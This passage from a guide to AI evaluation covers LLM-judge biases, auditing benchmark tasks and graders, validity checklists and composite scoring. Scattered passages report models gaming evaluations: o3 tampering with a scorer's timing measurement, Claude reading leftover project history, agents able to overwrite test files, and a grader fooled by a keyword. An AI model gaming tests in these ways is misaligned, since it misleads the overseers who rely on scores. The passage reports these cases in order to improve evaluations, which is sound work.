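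So the judge helps a little, but a worse judge would not help at all. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and in every case using the human labels directly for grading gave a more precise result than using the judge. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise result than human grading alone. The company saves more later if it can reuse the judge's same two rates for new models without labelling anything again. That only works if those rates are the same for every model's answers.

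### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

People often describe a judge by how often it agrees with human graders, but this can be misleading. Suppose human graders mark 85 of 100 answers as good, and a judge passes all 100. The judge agrees with them 85% of the time but catches none of the bad answers.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

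Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. The lawyer passes 85% of answers and the judge passes 100%, so both would pass an answer 0.85 × 1 = 85% of the time, and both would fail one 0.15 × 0 = 0% of the time. Observed and chance agreement are both 85%, so kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give 1.

When 60% of the answers are good, the judge that passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has an agreement of 89% and a kappa of about 0.77. If 95% of the answers are good, the same judge's agreement rises to 94%, but its kappa falls to about 0.55. Because kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge, the company should record the two pass rates alongside it.

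Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured both agreement and kappa for 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between pairs of chatbot answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The measured kappa was probably lower partly because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie.

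Their comparison between benchmarks is more useful for choosing a judge. On JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. So a judge's good result on someone else's benchmark is weak evidence that it can grade contract reports.

### Position, length, formatting and own-model preference

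Some of a judge's mistakes are systematic, and researchers usually study these by asking the judge to pick the better of two answers. Norman and colleagues showed each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. For each kind of bias, Soumik built 50 pairs in which the correct verdict was a tie. In some, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other was plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

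Five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Position (Norman and colleagues) | Length (Soumik) | Markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

Position bias is small for most of these judges. The worst of the 21, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.192, which means it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 for every judge, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but used pairs of identical answers. A judge can easily call those a tie, so the test may miss a bias that appears only when the answers differ. Running a judge several times with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Despite its bias, Qwen 3 8B was highly consistent from one run to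 the next, and so was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The two studies' results differ more sharply on length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. But they used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in other ways besides length. Soumik tested length alone more directly by trying to keep the content equal, and found that three of the five judges clearly favoured the longer version. All five could still pick the longer answer when it was better because the shorter one had been cut off.

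Formatting had the largest effect, and human preference doesn't seem to explain it. In a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

The evidence on whether judges favour their own model's answers is less clear. *MM-JudgeBias*, a 2026 benchmark for judges of images and text, compared the average scores that judges gave to answers from three models, and reports that the judges tended to score their own answers higher. Soumik had judges choose between Gemini's and Claude's answers to the same questions and found that they didn't consistently prefer answers from their own model family. A simple precaution is to use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the comparison.

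Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Soumik's most successful method has the judge score five criteria and reason step by step. It runs each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two verdicts differ. The method raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Length and formatting may affect a judge's verdict even when it grades one answer at a time. If one model writes in neat bullet points and another in plain paragraphs, the judge may pass more of the first model's bad answers. Its error rates then differ between the models, and a correction that uses the same pair of rates for both can make the results less accurate.

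Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen by the answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind.

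The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with pass rates that differed by only 9 percentage points, compared with 38 for Qwen's answers. The shared correction then enlarged a gap that already favored the wrong model, because it divided that gap by a number well below 1. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting range, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful.

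The contract company should therefore label some answers from every model it compares. If the judge passes good and bad answers from any of those models at similar rates, the lawyer's time is better spent grading the answers directly.

### What passing tests leaves out

Code graders can run tests to check whether a program works, but a project may have other reasons to reject a change. METR had four maintainers review 296 changes that AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted 68% of human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to allow for the inconsistency of human reviewers. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, and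 scores based on their decisions averaged about 24 points lower than scores based on the tests.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't properly fix the problem. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The result is therefore better evidence of what a test score means than of what the models could achieve with feedback.

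Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe it, the grading combines several methods:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Run tests, which a language model can adapt if the agent chose different function names or error messages |
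| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | Run the project's own commands |
| Do the agent's new tests detect the original problem? | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does it leave unrelated code alone? | Limit the files and the number of lines it may change |
| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | Ask an LLM judge with a rubric |

Under the hybrid rule, a change scores zero if it fails any blocker, meaning a criterion that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Otherwise it gets a weighted score across all the criteria.

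In one task, the agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, so the change would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of a long warning would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scores zero.

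The task authors also test their own graders. Each author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out as intended.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but uses larger changes, 55% more projects and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code that also exists in another, and the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on 2.0, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The eight models Cognition compares scored within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 and within 28 on 2.0.

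The share of changes acceptable to merge is at least as high as these percentages, and probably higher, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

FrontierCode 2.0 checks some requirements that its tasks don't state, because working them out is part of what it is meant to measure. This also seems to break the rule that a task should state everything the grader checks, but it is fair if a competent contributor could infer the requirement from the prompt and the existing code, such as the need to fix a bug in both places it appears. Expecting an agent to guess an arbitrary file path would not be fair.

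The harder problem is that maintainers can disagree about whether to merge a change, as METR's 68% shows, and a blocker turns one maintainer's opinion into a score of zero. The standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the merged version had overlooked. Some changes that score zero would probably get merged in practice.

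## Checking tasks and graders before trusting a score

The contract company could now run a model on its 40 contracts and get a score. But mistakes in the answer key may make the score too low, and a grader that accepts almost anything may make it too high. The company should look for these faults before it acts on the score. It should start with the checks that don't need a capable model, since they cost the least.

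### Trying answers that should pass or fail

The company can start by running each task's reference solution through the whole procedure, with the same files, time limits and graders that a model will face. Every reference solution should pass. The company should repeat this from time to time, because a task that once worked can break. In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. One task became impossible when a dataset disappeared from the web, as the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard describes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

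OSWorld, which tests how well agents use ordinary computer programs, had the same problem on a larger scale. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed. They estimate that this lowered a leading open agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points, the most that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could lower it. Moving a benchmark to new machines can also cause problems. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure.

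A reference solution can also pass when it shouldn't. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the reference solution accepts some internet addresses that the instructions rule out, and nobody noticed because the tests don't include such an address. *Every benchmark is broken*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author found this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asking it to rate the tests from 1 to 5. Claude gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The author, then a fellow at a company that builds tools for such audits, judged two of these false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge three more. The other ten had real faults, even though human reviewers had spent an average of three hours on each task in the benchmark.

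The next step is to run an agent that does nothing. In the contract company's test, an empty report is marked correct for every contract that meets all 12 requirements. If 10 of the 40 contracts are like that, doing nothing scores 25%, so a model's score of 30% is little evidence of skill. The company should keep these contracts, because they test for false alarms, but report the 25% next to the models' scores.

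Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with an agent that returns only empty replies. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so the agent passes these tasks. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o.

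This doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's score is undeserved. An agent might pass such a task by looking up the fare rules and explaining them to the customer, or by getting stuck, and the grader would score both the same. A stricter grader could check the transcript for the lookup and the refusal.

Another useful check is to run an agent that gives every possible answer. A few τ-bench tasks require the agent's messages to contain certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them. For contracts, the equivalent agent would flag all 12 terms in every report, and it should score badly.

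Finally, someone should try to pass the tasks by cheating. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the current version. The finished files are in a folder that the agent can read, and the tests check only the contents of the website's files, so an agent could pass by copying the finished files into the website without merging anything. The developers had already run an agent that tried to cheat on every task, and this flaw remained, so a single attempt doesn't prove that a task is secure. Anthropic found a similar leak in some of its internal evals, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the project history left over from earlier trials.

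### Asking experts to answer without the key

Running the reference solutions can't reveal a wrong answer key, because the solution and the key usually come from the same person. To catch one, the company can have its second lawyer reread the contracts without seeing the key, because someone who sees the key first may accept a reasonable-looking answer without working through the contract.

If the second lawyer disagrees with the key, either could be wrong, so the two lawyers should reread the contract together. Some disagreements will come from oversights, and others will mean that a required term needs rewording. If the lawyers still disagree on 5% of the items, a difference between models that score 95% and 98% may show only which lawyer's answers each model matches.

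Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, shows how many errors can survive without such a check. More than 1,000 subject experts helped develop it, with $500,000 in prizes. *Every benchmark is broken* recounts that after its release, researchers at FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science, reported that "about 30% of chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong". If that is right, a model that answered all of those questions correctly would score only about 70% on them, and a higher score would be suspicious. Few people can check questions this specialised, so a blind review is hardest to arrange for the tasks that most need one.

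METR gets a similar check as a by-product of its main measurement, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long a human expert takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. If they succeed, the task is possible and the instructions are probably clear enough. But this becomes expensive for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026).

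### Reading the transcripts

Once a capable model has run the tasks, someone should read what it did. With 40 contracts, the company can read all the transcripts. If it isn't clear what the model got wrong in a failed task, the task or the grader may be at fault.

CORE-Bench is the best-known example of how much this can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on its hardest version, which has 45 tasks. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran it in a different scaffold and looked into the failures, and the score ended up at 95%. People often cite this as a story about bad grading, but most of the increase came from the scaffold:

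| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Original result, with the leaderboard's own scaffold, CORE-Agent | 42% |
| Switch to Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code | 78% |
| Correct the grading of eight tasks and remove an impossible one | 95% |

The benchmark's designers had run each paper's code three times and used the spread of the results to calculate a range of acceptable answers. This worked for results that varied from run to run. But when all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader marked even a rounding difference as an error. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings.

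The leaderboard team hadn't noticed these faults earlier because the best agents scored only about 20% when it built the benchmark. Agents that can't get a paper's code to run never reach the point where rounding matters. So even a careful check at release isn't enough, and someone has to reread the transcripts when much better models arrive.

The corrections of December 2025 could only raise the score, because they came from reading failures. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later examined the passes as well. They had language models search the transcripts for three kinds of problem:

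- failed runs in which the agent had actually solved the task
- passed runs in which the agent hadn't reproduced the paper or had done the wrong calculation
- any run in which the agent could read the answer in a file that was already there

People then read all the failures and every run that the models had flagged. The search turned up 15 errors in the tasks or their grading. It also turned up shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks, which could let an agent pass them without doing the work they were supposed to test.

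Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a gap of about 8 points, down from 36. The tasks and some of the model's settings had changed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the scaffolds may not have caused all of the original gap.

After the repairs, most of the remaining failures look genuine. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 of them by cause. Most often, the agent chose the wrong metric or calculation (18 cases) or ran out of time while trying one fix after another (14). Only three failures involved rounding or format.

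They also built a second set of 30 tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering. In a first round of repairs, they removed 12 tasks, edited 8 and added 6. Runs with 12 more agents then exposed further errors, and they removed another five tasks. Different agents take different routes through a task, so a fault may show up only with particular agents.

Reviewing only failed runs can bias a score upward. METR reviewed many of the runs that an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed and identified seven problematic tasks. Some required tools that the agent didn't have, and others were ambiguous. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this a "highly biased procedure", because a similar review of successful runs might have lowered the estimate. However, excluding the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by the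 same proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

METR checks successful runs for cheating. When it asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the scorer's measurement of time instead. METR now runs each task six times and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people review the flagged runs before METR decides the score. If METR had counted cheating as success, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes.

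The choice of scoring rule made far more difference for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, one rule pushed the model's estimate past 270 hours. METR calculated three estimates and considered none robust.

Even an honest pass isn't always good enough. METR's maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests. METR's earlier study, *Research Update* (2025), came to the same conclusion about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the tests for 38% (±19 points) of a set of software tasks. The contract company's lawyer should likewise read some passing reports and check whether they would be usable.

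### Tasks with surprising results

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks has too many transcripts to read, but the results show where to look first. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking for easy tasks that agents always fail, because those tasks may be impossible, and for agents that succeed only on the hard tasks, because those tasks may contain shortcuts.

OpenAI used this approach to audit SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create in 2024. For the original version, experts had reviewed 1,699 software problems, with three experts per problem, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the remaining tasks.

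It ran o3 64 times on the benchmark and picked out the 138 problems that the model did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation and reject other correct ones | 35.5% |
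| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

An example of the first kind comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, like the missing file path in Terminal-Bench. An example of the second kind comes from sympy, a mathematics library. The original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

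The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because o3 had trouble with them, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If a model could never pass those 82 by fair means, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there may have been less than three points left to gain instead of the apparent 19.

Success on a nearly impossible task is a warning too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs that the model had seen parts of the benchmark in training.

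Checking only difficult problems misses tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that incorrect solutions passed the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, though it acknowledges that SWE-bench Pro is also imperfect. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate, meaning how often it accepts bad solutions, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. That figure comes from the company that makes FrontierCode.

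A task that weak models pass and strong models fail is also worth checking. Anthropic describes this kind of fault in several METR tasks, where the agent was instructed to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. If the target is 90% accuracy, a model that stops at exactly 90% has followed the instructions but fails, while a model that ignores the target and keeps going may pass. Anthropic says this penalised models like its own Claude, but doesn't give the number of tasks or the effect on scores.

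METR revised its task collection in January 2026. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. It also added 73 tasks. On the new collection, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and the time horizon of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because METR repaired old tasks and added new ones in the same revision, these figures don't show how much the repairs alone mattered.

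An evaluator can find such tasks in a large set by comparing, for each task, the models that passed it with the models that failed it, using their average scores on all the other tasks. Normally the models that passed have the higher average. If theirs is lower, someone should read the transcripts. This can also happen by chance, particularly with only a few models, so it is a reason to inspect the task but not to delete it. An evaluator who deletes every task on which a favourite model does badly will end up with a benchmark that overstates that model's ability.

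### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Researchers have tried to turn such lessons into checklists. In 2024, BetterBench, by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most of the benchmarks didn't report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and most had results that other people couldn't easily reproduce. Even a well-documented benchmark that is easy to rerun can give an agent credit for an empty reply.

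Zhu and colleagues wrote their checklist specifically for agents. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist covers two conditions that a trustworthy result has to meet:

- Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is supposed to measure. An impossible task breaks this condition, and so does a shortcut.
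- Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if, and only if, the agent has solved the task.

Ten items deal with task validity. They include fixing tool versions, clearing out leftovers between tasks, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and writing a program that solves each task automatically. Twenty items deal with outcome validity, and the type of grader determines which apply. For example, a grader that searches for a phrase has to handle the word "not", and one that compares databases has to check that nothing else has changed. The last 13 items cover reporting, such as publishing the code, estimating the effect of known faults, and comparing results with simple baselines.

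They then applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Besides the faults in τ-bench and OSWorld, they found these:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software features) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
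| KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory | Correctness is about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and an LLM judge accepts some empty replies | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

SWE-Lancer's test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite them without the password, so it could replace each test with one that always passes. The 100% is the score an agent could get by cheating, and doesn't mean that the published scores are wrong. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence of a real error, since it comes from re-examining programs that an AI system had produced.

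KernelBench also shows that running many tests isn't enough. ReLU, a common operation, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the random test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass thousands of tests.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites through known security holes. In one type of attack, the agent uses a command called SLEEP to make a database pause, then infers the database's contents from the delay. The grader only checked whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a request, even if the database never paused. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. In another type of attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this one suspiciously often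 because they could contact the server directly. Closing the loophole lowered success rates by 10%.

The checklist works better as a list of things to try than as a grade. Zhu and colleagues gave a benchmark one point for each item it satisfied, but the items aren't equally important. A benchmark could satisfy almost all of them and still be useless if an agent can rewrite the tests.

### Comparing the score with other tests

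A benchmark may pass all these checks and still not measure what its name suggests. The contract test, for instance, might mainly measure how well a model handles long documents. Psychologists check for this problem by comparing a test's scores with scores on other tests. The correlation should be strong for tests meant to measure the same ability and weaker for unrelated tests.

The difficulty with language models is that almost everything correlates. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better on most tests, so a test called "reasoning" and a test called "safety" might both largely reflect how capable the models are in general. A correction known as partial correlation estimates what two tests, A and B, still have in common once general capability, G, is taken out:

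r(A,B without G) = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

Here r_AB is the ordinary correlation between the two tests, and r_AG and r_BG are their correlations with a general capability score. Suppose two safety tests have a correlation of 0.8 across a group of models. If each also has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The tests then have essentially nothing in common apart from general capability, so their high correlation is not good evidence that both measure safety. If each had a correlation of only 0.5 with general capability, the result would be 0.73, and the tests would share something else, which might be safety.

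When scores on a safety test correlate strongly with capability, a developer can't use a higher score as evidence of safety progress beyond what greater capability would have brought anyway. The test can still be accurate, since more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, applies a more elaborate version of this idea to many tests at once. Social scientists often use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities plus measurement error. When Kearns fitted one to the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, a single factor dominated. That factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size, though it might have been mistaken for general intelligence.

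Computer scientists have instead approached the problem with scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. The version Kearns examined extracts abilities from benchmark scores but doesn't account for measurement error, so the abilities are hard to interpret and fit the particular benchmarks too closely.

Kearns combines the two approaches. In simplified form, the combined model is:

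ability = effect of model size + everything else

test score = weight × ability + measurement error

The first line allows larger models to be better without treating size itself as an ability. The second allows for noise in each test. The combined model fitted the data better than the ordinary latent factor model and no longer had the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on tests it hadn't seen more accurately than the scaling-law approach did.

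That is good evidence that a benchmark score can mix up size and ability, and that statistics can partly separate them. But the method doesn't show what to call an ability. If five "reasoning" tests all require the same answer format, they may share a factor because some models are bad at the format. Kearns argues that many imperfect tests can together give a reliable estimate. That is true when their errors are unrelated, but a fault shared by all the tests doesn't average out.

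The contract company has far too little data for any of this. If it compares five models on its own test and another contract benchmark and finds a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.99. It will learn more by reading the transcripts of a model that does well on one test and badly on the other, to find out why.

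## Combining many tasks into one benchmark and one score

The contract company can report a single percentage for its 40 contracts because they all test the same job. A benchmark that covers several jobs needs a rule for combining the results, and the choice of rule can change which model comes first.

### From GLUE to HELM

GLUE, released in 2018, gave each model one score for nine language tasks. Most involved classifying sentences or judging whether one sentence follows from another. SuperGLUE replaced these with eight harder tasks in 2019. MMLU, from 2020, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to business ethics. BIG-bench followed in 2022, and other researchers then collected 23 of its hardest tasks into BIG-Bench Hard.

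All of these average the scores. HELM, also from 2022, instead ranks models by how often each one beats the others. Besides accuracy, it records other measures, including fairness, robustness and efficiency. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls a benchmark cardinal if it uses the size of the scores, as an average does, and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task.

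### The make-up of the Intelligence Index

Composite indices combine whole benchmarks in the same way. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis has four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many files | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% |
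| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Command-line work in five scientific fields | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Knowing facts, and not making them up | 3,000 | 15% |
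| | HLE-Diamond | Very difficult academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The evals aren't weighted in proportion to their number of tasks. AA-Omniscience supplies 58% of the tasks but only 15% of the score. One CritPt problem is worth a quarter of a point on the 100-point index, about as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions.

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for an overall score of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score but twice the science score.

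The weights are a judgement about what matters, and Artificial Analysis has changed them. In June 2026 it gave agent tasks (now called knowledge work) 34% of the total, coding and science 24% each, and the general category 18%. With those weights, Mistral Large 4's category scores would combine to 27.2 instead of 26.0.

Some weights are less visible. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a type of score from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. To put this on the same scale as the other tests, Artificial Analysis uses

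score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. An extra 100 Elo points add 0.05 to this score and 0.75 of a point to the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the same 100 points would add twice as much, although the table of weights would still show 15%.

GDPval-AA, another test of knowledge work, was in the index only from January to October 2026, so any quoted index score should include the version. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, and that people know much less about how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

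For readers with a particular use in mind, Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into indices for single professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights depend on how often each ability comes up in that profession's work. In the finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30% and knowledge of business for 25%.

### Averaging over items or over subtests

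Suppose a legal benchmark has 1,000 short questions about contract law, 100 contracts to review and 100 contracts to draft. Two models get these scores:

| | Questions (1,000) | Review (100) | Drafting (100) | Average over items | Average over subtests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 50% | 82.5% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

The average over items counts all 1,200 items equally. Model A gets 990 of them right (900 + 40 + 50), or 82.5%, and leads by almost 6 points. The average over subtests gives each of the three jobs a third of the weight, which puts Model B ahead by almost 7 points.

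Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The average over items estimates how often a model would succeed if 83% of real work were short questions, which is unlikely. Benchmarks often have many short questions because those are easy to write and grade, not because people often need them answered. Weighting subtests equally avoids this problem but is arbitrary in another way, since splitting the drafting tasks into two subtests would raise their weight from a third to a half. The contract company cares only about review, so it should ignore both averages and choose Model B, which leads on review by 60% to 40%.

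The scores may also need adjusting for guesswork. If the short questions are multiple-choice with four options, a model that guesses will get about 25% of them right. The usual correction sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After rescaling, Model A's 90% on the multiple-choice questions becomes 86.7% and Model B's 80% becomes 73.3%. If the answers on the other subtests can't be guessed, those scores stay the same, and Model B's lead in the average over subtests shrinks from 6.7 points to 5.6. Rescaling widens the gap on the multiple-choice questions by a third, so they have more influence on the comparison. With yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, the gap would double and Model B's lead in the average would shrink to 3.3 points.

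### Counting wins

HELM uses mean win rate, which avoids the problem of different scales. A model's mean win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against every other model across all the subtests. Winning by one point counts as much as winning by forty. Model B beats Model A on two of the three subtests, so its win rate is 67% and Model A's is 33%.

Now two more models take the test:

| | Questions | Review | Drafting | Wins out of 9 | Win rate |
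|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 40% | 50% | 7 | 78% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 60% | 6 | 67% |
| Model C | 85% | 30% | 40% | 1 | 11% |
| Model D | 86% | 31% | 41% | 4 | 44% |

Model A now leads because Models C and D lose to it on everything but beat Model B on the short questions. That gives Model A six extra wins and Model B only four. Neither Model A's scores nor Model B's have changed, so their averages would stay the same.

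Model A's developer could even do this on purpose, by entering two weaker versions of its own model.

### Estimating an underlying ability

Averages and win rates work best when every model has a score on every test. Over several years this rarely happens, because the best models soon reach the ceiling of an old test and few people run old models on new tests.

Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different tests. They use item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), was a collaboration with safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which also paid for it.

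Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

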